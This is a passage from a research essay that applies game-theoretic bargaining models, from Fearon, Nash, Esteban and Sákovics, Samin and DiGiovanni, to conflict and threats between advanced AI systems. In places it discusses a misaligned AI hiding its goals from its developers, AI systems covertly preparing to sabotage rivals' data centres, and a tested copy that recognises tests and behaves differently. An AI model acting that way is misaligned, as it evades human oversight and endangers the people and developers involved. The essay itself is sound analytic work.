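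Under this proposal, the dispute about threats is partly factual. If B has bound itself to burn the data centres, the war that would actually happen is the threat point. If B hasn't, and both sides would fight competently, that war is the equilibrium. Critics of threats would still object to rewarding B's commitment, however firm it is.

### When the two sides disagree about the odds

Suppose nothing is burned, A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, and B puts its own at 0.6. At least one of them must be wrong, because the two chances add up to more than 1. A now demands at least 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and B demands at least 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. These demands add up to 1.1, so no division satisfies both, and A and B will fight.

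Their estimates add up to 1.4, which is 0.4 more than is possible. They can still make a deal if this excess is no larger than the combined cost of war, but here that cost is only 0.3. If war would cost A 0.2 and B 0.3, the same overconfident systems could settle on any share for A between 0.6 and 0.7. Making failure less harmful therefore has a drawback. Halving the cost of war also halves how overconfident the systems can be and still reach a deal, unless both keep bargaining as though war cost as much as before.

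Fearon's historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The Russians made no real concessions, largely because they didn't believe Japan would dare to attack.

Emotion can lead to this kind of disagreement, and so can complexity, since competent analysts may draw different conclusions from the same facts. But Fearon asks whether fully rational parties could disagree. He follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that such parties would form the same beliefs if they had the same information. If they disagree, then, each must know something the other doesn't. Even then, each should distrust its own estimate, because it knows the other has private information too. If they shared what they knew, they would agree on the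 odds and could find a deal.

### Why talking may not help

The parties may not share what they know because each also wants a good deal, and so has a reason to lie. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had been expecting bluster, and the warning had little effect. Japan had a different problem in 1904. It couldn't convince Russia of its strength without explaining how it planned to win, which might have ruined the plan.

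The parties may also agree about the odds but not know how much a war would hurt the other side. Suppose B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4, and A makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand. If A demands 0.6, its chance of winning, B will accept whatever its cost is. A higher demand gets A more if B accepts, but B will fight if its cost is less than the amount demanded above 0.6. By Fearon's formula, A does best to demand 0.75, which carries a 37.5% risk of war. That demand gets A about 0.656 on average, compared with 0.6 from the safe demand, so running the risk is rational for A.

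If B can make an announcement first, it will say whatever leads A to demand the least, so A has no reason to believe it. Fearon proves that such talk leaves the risk of war unchanged, provided A doesn't choose its demand at random. To be believed, B has to do something whose drawbacks would deter it if it were less willing to fight. Mobilising troops is an example, but it can also make war more likely.

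### Deals that the parties can't trust

Two sides can also fight when neither has any secrets, if every possible deal would give at least one of them a reason to break it. An advantage to striking first may create this problem. Suppose A would win 80% of the time if it struck first but only 40% if B did. A would do better by attacking first unless it got at least 0.7, and B would unless it got at least 0.4. These are the same incompatible demands as before, but this time both sides have the odds right. Many divisions would be better for both than war, but under any of them at least one side would do better still by striking first.

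Fearon compares rivals who would each gain from striking first to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because the one who gets shot can't retaliate. He doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to cause wars between states by themselves, and thinks they more often narrow the bargaining range and make other problems worse. Software that could disable a rival in seconds might be closer to the gunslingers' case.

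A shift in power can have a similar effect. Suppose the prize yields 1 in every period, and each period counts for 90% as much as the one before, so that holding it forever is worth 10. A would win a war today with 60% probability, but its chances are about to improve. War would reduce B's payoff by 2, whoever wins. By Fearon's condition, B will attack now if A's chance of winning is about to rise above roughly 69%, even if A offers B the entire prize for the current period, because A can't commit to being as generous once it is stronger. B attacks to avoid the worse settlement it would have to accept later, and it may do so even if it doesn't expect A to attack.

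One remedy is for A to limit its own growth or hand over some of the source of its new strength. In older European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. Two AI systems could do the same with compute, but a transfer would also strengthen the recipient in a conflict. Fearon describes a similar problem with strategic territory, where Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands in 1939, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. In later work, Fearon found that this kind of problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer would sharply change the odds of winning. Compute should be less dangerous than an island fortress because the systems can transfer it a little at a time.

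### Agreements in the shadow of conflict

Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, think that if fighting would give one side more than the other, the stronger side shouldn't have to split the surplus evenly. In their example, two siblings inherit ten euros. If they fought over it in court, seven euros would be wasted, the sibling with the better lawyer would get two, and the other would get one. Nash's rule gives each sibling their fallback plus half of the seven euros saved by not fighting, for a split of 5.50 to 4.50.

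Esteban and Sákovics reach a different answer in steps. Neither sibling will accept less than a fight would bring, so they can agree that the stronger gets at least two euros and the weaker at least one. That leaves seven euros in dispute. If they fought over those, the stronger sibling would again get twice as much as the weaker, so they can divide another part of the money in the same proportion. They continue until nothing is left, and end up with 6.67 and 3.33 euros.

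In the war model, this method gives A about 0.71 and B about 0.29, in proportion to their fallbacks of 0.5 and 0.2. It also gives the 80 to 20 odds of Gatlen's lottery, where Nash's rule gave 65 to 35.

Esteban and Sákovics use the equilibrium of the fight as the fallback, so unlike Nash, they don't need an umpire to make the parties carry out their threats. They object that under Nash's rule, the more destructive a fight would be, the closer the deal gets to an even split, however unequal the two sides are.

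However, their proportional answer assumes that a fight over less wastes less. This is plausible for lawyers' fees but less so for wars. If a war reduced A's payoff by 0.1 and B's by 0.2 however little was at stake, then after the first step B would rather give up the remaining 0.3 than fight for it, and A would end up with 0.8. The proportional rule also gives nothing to a party that would gain nothing by fighting. If B's fallback were zero, A would get the whole prize, even though A would still lose half of it by going to war.

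*Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (Soileau, 2008) applies similar steps to a fallback that is itself a lottery. If talks fail, a fair coin toss picks one party to dictate the outcome, and that party may not deprive the other of anything unless it benefits from doing so. Neither party will accept less than it expects from the coin toss, which rules out some agreements. Repeating the argument with the agreements that remain eventually leaves only one. For the earlier pie shared between a risk-neutral and a risk-averse agent, this gives the risk-neutral agent about 63%, compared with 67% under Nash's rule. A war is a similar lottery, except that the odds are uneven and fighting uses up resources.

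### Dividing by the chance of victory

Superintelligent systems might not need such careful arguments. LessWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes Scott Alexander, who imagines a human-made AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and an alien AI that wants to fill it with thumbtacks. If both can predict that the first would win a war 60% of the time, fighting seems pointless, and they could instead replace themselves with a single successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. The successor could use each resource for whichever product it suits better, and it would present a united front to any third party.

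In the war model, Nash's rule gives a 60–40 split only if war would be equally damaging to both sides. A side's share of the deal can differ greatly from its odds of winning. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, for instance, Agent-4 and Deep-2 get 75% of space despite having only about a 10% chance of taking over.

Still, there is a good argument for dividing the stakes according to the odds of winning. Because both sides lose something by fighting, a share equal to *p* always lies within the bargaining range. Two systems that agreed on the odds could use this rule without knowing how much the other would lose by fighting. In the example where A didn't know B's losses from fighting, A's safe demand was equal to its 60% chance of winning. But A could expect more by demanding 75% and risking war, so it might not accept the rule.

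The systems would also have to agree on the odds of winning, which better prediction would help with to some extent. Fearon suspects that limited reasoning may have caused more disagreements about military strength than secrets have. Leaders who reasoned well would treat an opponent's firmness as evidence that their own side was weaker than they had thought. He knows of no clear case in which leaders did this, but a superintelligent system presumably would.

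Secrets would remain a problem. If A has found a flaw in B's software, B may be unable to predict the war correctly without finding it too. A can't reveal the flaw, because B would fix it. They might jointly build a program that examines both sides' secrets, announces only the odds and then deletes itself. Each would have to trust that the program saw everything and leaked nothing, but a system that is very good at inspecting others may be just as good at faking what it shows them. Two systems from different developers may also start with different assumptions, so they could disagree even after sharing all their information. The temptation to strike first would remain even if both sides knew the odds exactly.

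### A war that nobody has seen

When two parties settle, they never find out what would have happened if they had fought. The comment that recommends using the real outcome as the fallback notes this difficulty, and suggests assuming that some talks will always fail and using the outcomes of those that do. This could work for lawsuits or strikes, which are common enough to leave a record, but it is much harder for two AI systems that might fight only once, for control of everything.

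Even a long record of wars could mislead, because if overconfidence and surprise attacks cause many of the wars that happen, those wars are a poor guide to the ones the parties avoided. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular war breaks out is partly chance.

In the war model, a mistake about the odds affects the deal more than an equal mistake about the costs. Overestimating A's chance of winning by 0.1 raises A's share under Nash's rule by 0.1, whereas getting either side's cost wrong by 0.1 changes it by only 0.05. A deal based on a wrong estimate can still be better for both sides than war. With the original costs, this is true of a split of 0.65 to 0.35 as long as A's true chance of winning is between 45% and 75%.

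### Wars that destroy the prize, spread or stop early

The basic model also assumes that the winner gets the whole prize intact. If a war would destroy half of it, the fallbacks drop to 0.2 for A and 0 for B, and Nash's rule gives A 0.6 instead of 0.65. If a war would destroy all of it, A's share falls to 0.55. Esteban and Sákovics object to this drift towards equality, but it seems reasonable here, because A's better odds of winning matter less when less of the prize would survive, and not at all when none would.

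A third party can have the same effect. Alexander points out that even the winner of a war might be too weak to defend itself afterwards. If an outsider would seize the prize from the winner half the time, the fallbacks are the same as if war destroyed half of it. A weak system could also bring in outsiders. Gatlen suggests that DeepCent's system might convince the world to shut down both itself and its stronger rival, which would give the weaker system a threat much like burning the data centres.

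An audience can make fighting more attractive. Fearon notes that a small state may fight a losing war to show others that it is hard to conquer. If such a reputation were worth 0.1 to A, it would cancel out A's cost of war and raise A's share under Nash's rule to 0.7. If reputation were worth more than 0.3 to the two sides combined, no surplus would be left to divide.

Wars can also stay limited. Esteban and Sákovics observe that countries at war may still agree not to bomb civilians or use certain weapons, and that India and Pakistan have tacitly limited their conflict to border skirmishes. Each side can see if the other breaks such an agreement, and knows that a wider war would follow. So failed talks between two AI systems might lead to a small fight followed by more talks.

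A small fight could make agreement possible, because fighting is one of the few credible ways to show strength. When A put its chance of winning at 0.8 and B put its own at 0.6, no deal was acceptable to both. Suppose A then tries a raid that fails, and lowers its estimate to 0.65. A would now accept a share of 0.55, and B would still accept 0.4. These shares total less than 1, so the two can settle.

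## Whether threats can be refused, and who commits first

In the war model, B commits to burning the data centres only because it expects this to make A offer a better deal. If B knew that A would never improve its offer in response, B would have no reason to commit, and the fallback would again be an ordinary war. A party might therefore escape threats by refusing to give in to them, whichever bargaining rule the two sides use.

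This reasoning holds if B can see the refusal in advance. Some writers expect highly capable agents to be so clearly unwilling to give in that hardly anyone will threaten them. Others reply that a threatener may commit to its threat before it can see how its target will respond.

### When refusing works

In a simplified hold-or-strike game where only B can strike, B gets 45 without threats. Suppose B commits to striking unless A gives in. B then gets 53 if A gives in and 16 if A refuses. The threat is worth making only if B thinks the chance of A giving in is above 78%, so even a moderate reputation for refusing would protect A.

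But A must still refuse once B has made the threat, when giving in would get A 47 and refusing only 10. An agent that picks the option with the best outcome at each decision will give in, and B can predict this. Supporters of refusal therefore appeal to theories of rational choice in which an agent follows the policy it would want others to predict. In the best known of these, logical decision theory, A chooses as though it were deciding what its reasoning outputs everywhere, including inside B's predictions of A, so it needs no separate act of commitment.

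An agent that refuses threats also has to recognise them. On this account, a harm is a threat only if someone arranged it to influence the target. A bank that repossesses a house when the owner stops paying is protecting its own money rather than making a threat, so the owner should pay. Likewise, a driver should swerve to avoid a boulder that has rolled down a hill by itself. But a threatener can try to disguise a threat as one of these other harms, for instance by sending a representative who has no authority to negotiate. The agent should still refuse, since giving in would attract more threats. Two AI systems from different developers may find it hard to tell whether each other's stubbornness is natural or designed to influence the other side.

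### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Flat refusal is harsh when the other side has made an honest mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky described a graded version of refusal in a work of fiction, and Mikhail Samin later argued that agents could use it against threats in general.

Yudkowsky's example is an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. Suppose there are 12 units to divide and the responder considers 6 each fair. If the proposer wants to keep 7, the responder should accept with a probability just under 6/7. The proposer then expects slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6 units, which is less than it would get by offering an even split. If the proposer wants 8, the responder should accept with a probability just under 6/8, for the same reason.

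| Proposer keeps | Responder gets | Accept just under | Proposer expects just under | Responder expects about | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 86% | 6 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 4 | 75% | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 67% | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 11 | 1 | 55% | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The responder's acceptance rate should fall further below the limit as the offer gets worse, so that greedier proposals earn the proposer slightly less. For example, if the responder accepts 85% of the time when the proposer keeps 7 and 73% of the time when the proposer keeps 8, the proposer expects 5.95 from the first offer and 5.84 from the second. The responder expects 4.25 from the first offer, but would get nothing if it always refused.

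Honest disagreement still wastes some of what the two sides could share. Suppose the proposer did the harder part of the work and sincerely thinks it deserves 7 units, while the responder thinks 6 each is fair. On average they lose 1.7 of the 12 units. If each sincerely thinks it deserves 7, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/7 and the average loss doubles to 3.4. If each thinks it deserves 9, they lose an average of 8 units, or two-thirds of the total. Two AI systems could easily differ this much, for instance if one judged fairness by the ROSE value and the other by Nash's deal with threats.

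In Yudkowsky's story, the players are children who gradually arrive at a shared idea of fairness, so they reject fewer and fewer offers. Samin thinks agents dealing with truly alien minds probably shouldn't adjust this way, because someone could get them to accept unfair offers by continuing to make them. Without that adjustment, though, the losses from honest disagreement would recur every time the two agents met.

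Repeated offers create another problem. A proposer could ask for 11 units and, if the responder refused, offer an even split. If the responder accepted the first offer 54% of the time and always accepted the second, the proposer would expect 8.7 units. The responder therefore has to reject all the early offers and apply the graded rule only to the last one. But it may not know which offer is the last, and a proposer sometimes has a good reason to improve its offer, such as new information about what the goods are worth.

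To extend the rule to threats, let *d* be what the other side demands, *f* its fair share and *b* what it gets if refused. The target should give in with a probability just under

(*f* − *b*)/(*d* − *b*)

In Samin's version of Chicken, a crash costs each driver 100. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, the one who swerves gets −1, and the fair payoff is 2. If one driver commits to going straight, the formula gives the other a swerve probability of 102/105, so the other should swerve about 97% of the time. The occasional crash makes the commitment unprofitable, and the responding driver expects about −4, compared with −100 for never swerving.

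B's strike is harder to deter because B loses so little by carrying it out. By the formula, A should give in about 78% of the time and suffer the strike the other 22%. A then expects 39 units, against 47 if it always gave in. A makes up the difference only when its policy prevents threats, since it gets 55 from a counterpart that doesn't make one. If every counterpart would threaten an agent that always gave in, graded refusal is better for A than always giving in as long as fewer than half of them threaten it anyway. The limit for flat refusal is about 18%.

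These calculations also require A to know B's payoffs. If A can't tell how much a strike would hurt B, it can't work out how often to give in. Samin then advises refusing outright, or giving in so rarely that B certainly wouldn't gain from making the threat. Two systems with unrelated goals could often lack this knowledge, and would then have to use the policy that does worst when deterrence fails.

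### Threats that come before the refusal

Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, who led the work on renegotiation programs, thinks the argument for refusal assumes too much about the other side. His *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) discusses the policy of demanding a fair share and rejecting unfair demands in proportion to how unfair they are. He argues that this policy would solve the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopted it, or if the other agent chose its own policy in response.

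A's refusal to give in to threats may not deter B. A refuses to adapt its policy to B's demands so that B can't exploit it, but B can reason the same way. B may lock in a high demand without looking at A's policy, hoping that enough counterparts will comply. When A then refuses, B carries out the threat, and both are worse off than if B had known from the start that A would refuse.

DiGiovanni also doubts that capable agents would all arrive at the same policy. They might accept the same decision theory and still model the problem differently, or notice different evidence about each other. There is also no single most effective way to bargain for them to discover, because what works depends on the other bargainers, and two systems may have learned from very different bargainers.

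The graded rule is more vulnerable than flat refusal to proposers' mistaken beliefs about responders. It leaves an unfair proposer only slightly worse off than a fair one, so a proposer who sees even a small chance that a responder will accept anything expects to gain from an unfair demand. Suppose a proposer in the game with 12 units thinks that 10% of responders accept anything, while the rest accept an 11 to 1 split 54% of the time. It expects about 6.4 units from asking for 11, compared with 6 from a fair offer. Graded responders could deter it by accepting less than 49.5% of the time. If proposers thought that half of all responders accepted anything, the limit would fall to 9%, and if they thought that more than 55% did, even flat refusal wouldn't deter them.

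Samin doesn't accept that timing should matter. An agent can decide which policy is best at any time, and it doesn't have to treat a demand differently because it came first. Even if the other player can no longer back down from a threat, the agent should respond exactly as it would to a player who still could. Agents that foresee this will not make themselves unable to back down. In a 2026 discussion of the Center's research agenda, Samin said that smart agents with the right decision theory would solve the problem straightforwardly.

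DiGiovanni replied that this shows only that threatening such an agent is a mistake for someone who knows its policy. Bob may have committed earlier, when he expected a different policy. DiGiovanni's argument is stronger, because Samin's depends on Bob learning the policy before he commits, and he may not. Samin's rule does limit the damage, however. In the version of Chicken above, a driver who had bound himself by mistake would cause a crash only 3% of the time. But this works only if the target can still respond, and neither driver can swerve if both have bound themselves.

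A related proposal is for agents to be updateless, meaning they follow the policy they would have chosen before learning anything about the other side. This prevents some foolish commitments, since the agent can do whatever a wiser version of its earlier self would have wanted. But DiGiovanni points out that two updateless agents who ignore each other's demands are again playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves. With Samin's payoffs, each should go straight if it is more than about 95% sure the other will swerve. In the earlier version of Chicken, where a crash was milder, 67% would be enough. Nothing ensures that both agents start from the same beliefs, so both could pass the threshold and crash.

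DiGiovanni thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, partly because more counterparts will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. But he objects to treating the risk as negligible.

### What happens before the bargaining starts

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes two AI agents, Alice and Bob, in a dispute over a resource. Each eventually commits to a program that will bargain on its behalf. The model divides their interaction at time *T*, the first moment when each knows exactly which program the other has committed to.

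After *T*, the programs output their demands and what they would do if bargaining failed, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. If the demands are compatible, Alice and Bob divide the resource accordingly. Otherwise, each carries out its reported fallback policy. The parties therefore choose the disagreement point themselves, as in Nash's model. But in Nash's game each party sees the other's threat before making a demand, whereas here a program can make both its demand and its fallback depend on the other program.

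For example, Alice's program might check whether it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept whatever she insisted on. If so, it demands everything. If not, it insists on at least half and fights if Bob's program refuses. Programs like this can adapt to each other, so neither agent has to choose between making a rigid demand and giving in to whoever commits first.

Before *T*, each agent decides what to commit to and when. It can commit to part of a policy and leave the rest until it has thought more or developed better ways to bind itself. For instance, it might hand later decisions to a successor with a particular decision theory, or adopt a public norm of treating both sides alike. It can also spend the time preparing, or open and close the channels through which it learns about the other agent's commitments.

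Closing a communication channel can be a defence against threats. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she is committed to it. In the meantime, Bob might commit to a very high demand, but only if he expects the news to influence her. Alice can show him that it won't by cutting herself off until her own commitment is ready. The danger is that Bob may do the same, so that each commits without knowing what the other has done.

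Most game theorists would now look for a Nash equilibrium. DiGiovanni does not, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "equilibrium"* explains why. An equilibrium requires each agent to have fairly accurate beliefs about the other's program, but Alice and Bob could choose from a huge range of programs, and each may have a reason not to find out what the other has chosen.

If Bob looks up Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing his own, he can avoid a clash. But if Alice's program can detect that he looked, she has reason to make it demand more when he does, because someone who looks first is probably willing to adapt. Bob could instead commit, without looking, to a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash, but Alice then has reason to demand more from such programs. If Bob would rather risk a fight than accept the terms he would get by adapting, he will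 commit without looking to a program that doesn't back down.

Experience may not correct the agents' beliefs either. Alice can study how Bob bargained in earlier disputes, but those may have been much smaller, and Bob may have since changed his mind about how others reason. She could also ask what she would do in his place, but this works only if he thinks much like she does.

This is a convincing reason not to assume equilibrium in a first, high-stakes encounter. But the model doesn't predict how often bargaining will fail, because that depends on what each agent believes. It also leaves out secrets, unreliable commitments, third parties and the choices of human developers. Third parties might matter most for refusal, because an agent that faces many possible threateners has more to gain from showing that it doesn't give in.

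### Two demands for 60%

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives the simplest example of this kind of failure. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both lock in the demand before they find out, so together they have claimed 120% of the resource and neither can back down.

This can happen even if neither AI is reckless. Suppose there are 100 units, which the two would split evenly if neither locked in a demand. If only one locks in a demand for 60, the other settles for 40. If both do, they fight and get nothing. Locking in is then the better choice for an AI that thinks the other is less than 20% likely to do so. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each locks in 20% of the time and they clash 4% of the time. But if each believes the other is only 10% likely to lock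 in, both do and they clash. DiGiovanni's doubts about equilibrium therefore matter a lot here, since the same payoffs can lead to a 4% chance of a clash or a 100% chance, depending on what the AIs believe about each other.

Each AI could try to avoid conflict by demanding 60% unless it found that the other had already made an incompatible commitment. But announcing this conditional commitment invites the other AI to make a high demand, so an AI may prefer a commitment with no exceptions.

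Faster verification makes it less likely that both systems lock in their demands, but only if they aren't racing. If each planned to lock in at a random moment of the same day, and held off if it had already verified that the other had done so, both would lock in about 8% of the time with a one-hour verification delay and about 0.1% of the time with a one-minute delay. But each AI has an incentive to commit first, and if both act at the earliest opportunity, both will lock in even when the delay is very short.

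The clash need not destroy everything if the AIs commit to punishing an excessive demand only in part, as a comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests. In this case, the AIs would start with 50 units each. Each would destroy whatever the other held above 40, plus half a unit for every unit its own holding fell below 60. They would end up with 20 units each, losing 60 between them. Like the safe Pareto improvements discussed earlier, this would make failure less harmful, but both AIs would have to build it into their commitments in advance.

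### Commitment in formal models

In 1960, Thomas Schelling described bargaining as a struggle in which each side tries to convince the other that it has bound itself. Vincent Crawford formalized the idea in 1982. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, builds on this work with a model in which two players can each stay flexible or give up a small part of their payoff to commit to a share of at least half. If only one commits, the flexible player takes what is left. If both stay flexible, they keep the existing division, and if they make incompatible commitments, they get nothing.

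In this model, when the players meet only once, each either commits to demanding the whole prize or doesn't commit at all. A player has no reason to commit to its existing share or less, because it does better by staying flexible. Any commitment is therefore a demand for more than the player already has, and two such demands always clash. Since a smaller demand is no safer than a larger one, an AI that commits should demand everything rather than stop at 60%.

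The resulting waste can be very large. Suppose the existing division is half each, payoffs rise in proportion to the shares, and committing costs 1% of the prize. In the equilibrium where both players choose at random, each demands everything 98% of the time, so they destroy the prize about 96% of the time. In another equilibrium, one player demands everything and the other stays flexible, which is unfair but wastes almost nothing. These extreme results depend on the assumption that a flexible player accepts even a share of zero. Rejecting very unfair demands, as Samin recommends, would make demanding everything less attractive.

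Pei's main result is more encouraging. If the players bargain repeatedly and each division becomes the starting point for the next round, there are equilibria in which both commit to half in almost every round. The players must care enough about the future, and the cost of commitment must be small enough. Commitment protects the fair division because if a player stayed flexible to save that cost, the other might take everything and set a damaging precedent. The result might apply to AI systems that divide up compute every month, but not to a single fight for control of everything, because a clash in Pei's model destroys only one round's prize.

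The players in Pei's model can tell what the other has demanded. In Wolitzky's *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (2022), one side claims part of a prize, and the other gets only a noisy signal of how much before deciding whether to fight. For instance, a state builds an installation on a disputed island and its rival can't tell whether it is for military use. The two sides sometimes fight even though none of the causes of war that Fearon identified seems to be at work, since they know each other's preferences and the prize is divisible.

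If the responder always accepted, the claimant would take more than the whole prize, and the responder would do better to fight. So the responder has to fight when the signal looks bad enough. In every equilibrium in which the responder ever accepts, the claimant takes exactly the whole prize, leaving the responder indifferent between accepting and fighting. If errors in the signal are normally distributed, Wolitzky's formula for the most peaceful equilibrium gives a 17% chance of conflict when the typical error is 30% of the prize, about 4.5% when it is 10%, and 0.3% when it is 1%. Reassurance from the claimant doesn't help, because it would say the same thing whatever it had taken.

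Repetition helps the responder deter the claimant if both sides see the same signal. The responder can then set a threshold and fight whenever the signal crosses it, and both sides will know if it fails to do so. If only the responder sees the signal, it may be unable to deter the claimant from taking everything, although conflict can still be rare. If a fight never ends once it begins, the probability that the two sides are at war approaches 1 over time.

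Wolitzky finds that when two parties take turns making claims, a party does better if the other sees its claims clearly and it sees the other's poorly. His example is a firm with skilled lawyers and a chief executive who is too busy to read counteroffers. This supports DiGiovanni's point about closing information channels. It also shows why two AI systems can't be relied on both to make themselves easy to inspect and to inspect each other carefully, because each wants the other to see its commitments but may prefer not to see the other's.

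### Seeing commitments in time

A policy of refusing threats therefore deters B only if B learns of it before committing. A developer could help by publishing a bargaining policy for its AI well before any dispute, in a form that others can audit. A misaligned system can't easily do this for itself if it is hiding its goals from its developers, because announcing how it would bargain over those goals would reveal its misalignment. Agent-4, in the AI Futures Project's scenario, can safely reveal its policy only to other systems that are also hiding something.

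Whether a threat can be refused also depends on whether the systems can verify each other's commitments. Checking a fixed demand might be fairly easy if one system can read the other's code, but checking what a system would have done in other circumstances is harder. An older proposal by Yudkowsky shows why this matters. Each agent starts with the outcome it considers fair and moves step by step to outcomes that are worse for both if the other disagrees. The payoffs might go from 100 each to 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then to 96 and 98. The two agents should eventually meet at an outcome that wastes some value but is better than a fight, and neither gains by exaggerating its idea of fairness.

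DiGiovanni objects that this procedure tempts bargainers to demand more, just as safe Pareto improvements do. In his example, a misaligned AI called Clippy expects its aligned counterpart, Friendly, to back down without a fight. Clippy has reason to decline the procedure unless it can verify that accepting won't lead Friendly to demand more.

Access to a system's weights might make such checks possible. A party with a copy of the other system could run it through many simulated negotiations and see when it gives in. But the copy might recognise the tests and behave differently, and the original could have adopted a new policy in the meantime.

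## Whether building threats pays

Even against a rival that might give in, building a threat is worthwhile only if the expected gain outweighs the resources it takes. In the hold-or-strike game, the ability to strike took no resources. In practice, a system that wants to be able to sabotage a rival's data centres has to find a way in and keep it secret, which uses compute that could have served its goals.

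In that game, each side gained from its threat only because a strike would hurt the other side more than the side that struck. Systems that cared only about their own worst case if talks failed would both hold instead. Holding guarantees A 10 units, while striking guarantees it only 5. Holding guarantees B 0, while striking could leave it with −4. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) shows that in some games, two players who both choose this way each do better than in any Nash equilibrium.

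### The cost of building

Suppose each system has to spend 3 units before the talks to be able to strike. The table shows what each system gets from the deal, minus anything it spent on building that ability.

| Who arms | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 55 | 45 |
| Only A | 59.5 | 37.5 |
| Only B | 47 | 50 |
| Both | 51.5 | 42.5 |

Arming gains A 4.5 units whatever B does, and it gains B 5 units whatever A does. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both arm and both end up worse off than if neither had. When strikes were free, B ended up half a unit ahead.

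Making weapons more expensive doesn't help until one side stops building them. A stops when the cost reaches 7.5 units, and B stops at 8. At a cost just below 7.5, the two systems would together spend almost 15 units on weapons whose effects nearly cancel out.

Whether a threat is worth building also depends on where the units come from. If A spends 3 of its own 30 units, its fallback and the total to be shared both fall by 3, so A loses all 3. If A instead takes them from the 50 units that the systems can use only by agreement, the total falls by 3 but neither fallback changes, so each side loses half of what A spends. A would then keep arming until it had used 15 units, and B until it had used 16.

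### When talks may fail

A threat is also more expensive if its maker sometimes has to carry it out. Arming gains A 7.5 units if there is a deal and loses it 5 if talks break down. Ignoring the cost of building, it pays if the chance of breakdown is below

7.5/(7.5 + 5) = 60%

A spends the 3 units whether or not talks succeed, which lowers the limit to (7.5 − 3)/(7.5 + 5), or 36%. B gains 8 from a deal and loses 4 in a breakdown, so its limit is about 67% before subtracting the 3 units and 42% after.

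These limits are high, so an ordinary risk of failure won't stop either side from arming, but it does make the result worse. If one negotiation in ten fails, A's expected payoff is 52.5 units when neither side arms and about 46.6 when both do, while B's falls from 42.5 to about 37.6. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* points out that a side that chose its fallback only for leverage will wish it had chosen another once talks start to fail. A would decide differently because of this only if failures were common enough to outweigh the better deals.

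Arming can become a mistake if it makes breakdown more likely, for instance because the other side refuses to negotiate under threat. Suppose 10% of talks fail when neither side arms. If only A arms, it has more to lose from a breakdown, which would take it from 62.5 units to 25. Arming then benefits A only if the chance of breakdown rises to no more than about 19%. If only B arms, its limit is about 20%. Either side would still benefit from arming if a large risk of breakdown existed anyway, but in this example arming is a mistake if it adds about ten percentage points to the risk.

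### Weapons that provoke an attack

B may also discover A's weapon before it is ready and strike first. If A then got 10 units, as it does when only B strikes, arming would leave A worse off on average whenever the chance of such an attack was above about 9%.

In a single negotiation, B would have little reason to attack. Attacking would leave it with 16 units instead of 45, while A's weapon would reduce its share by only 7.5. But suppose the two systems divide 100 units every month, and one strike would end A's weapons programme for good. B would lose 29 units in the first month and save 7.5 in each later one, so after four more months its savings would exceed its loss.

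Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, identify two conditions that each guarantee peace in a model of this problem. In the first, the shift in power from arming is worth less than the arms cost, so nobody arms. In the second, the shift is worth more than the arms cost but less than a preventive war would cost the two sides, so one side arms and the other accepts it. If neither condition holds, the outcome depends heavily on how well the rival can detect arming. Suppose a secret weapon costs A 3 units and would gain it 7.5, and discovery would cancel that gain without harming A in any other way. A 60% chance of detection would then reduce A's expected gain to 3 units, which only covers the cost of the weapon.

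Mutual restraint has limits too. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models states that arm partly to get their way on disputed issues. They can agree to arm less, but only if neither would then prefer attacking to keeping the peace. Arming to deter an attack also raises the cost of peace, which makes attacking more tempting and requires still more deterrence. In separate work on arms races, Fearon finds that departing from the expected build-up risks armed conflict, and that the risk is greater early in the race. Such a departure might therefore be more dangerous between two AI systems that have just begun to arm than between two that have been arming for a while.

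### Safer talks can mean more weapons

Making talks more reliable also makes threats safer to build, which can leave both systems worse off. If 45% of talks fail, neither system arms, and they can expect 43.75 and 33.75 units. If a better negotiating procedure cuts the failure rate to 35%, both arm, and they can expect only about 34.2 and 25.2. At a failure rate of 10%, both would still arm, but they would do better than at 45%.

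In *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2013) find the same effect in a model where the failure rate isn't fixed. Two countries secretly decide whether to arm, and then each demands a share of a prize. If the demands are incompatible, they fight. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, and an armed country would beat an unarmed one 80% of the time. If each country thinks the other is at least 58% likely to be armed, they can always settle on equal shares. Between 41% and 58%, they fight only if both are armed. Below 41%, an armed country always fights, because the other is probably unarmed.

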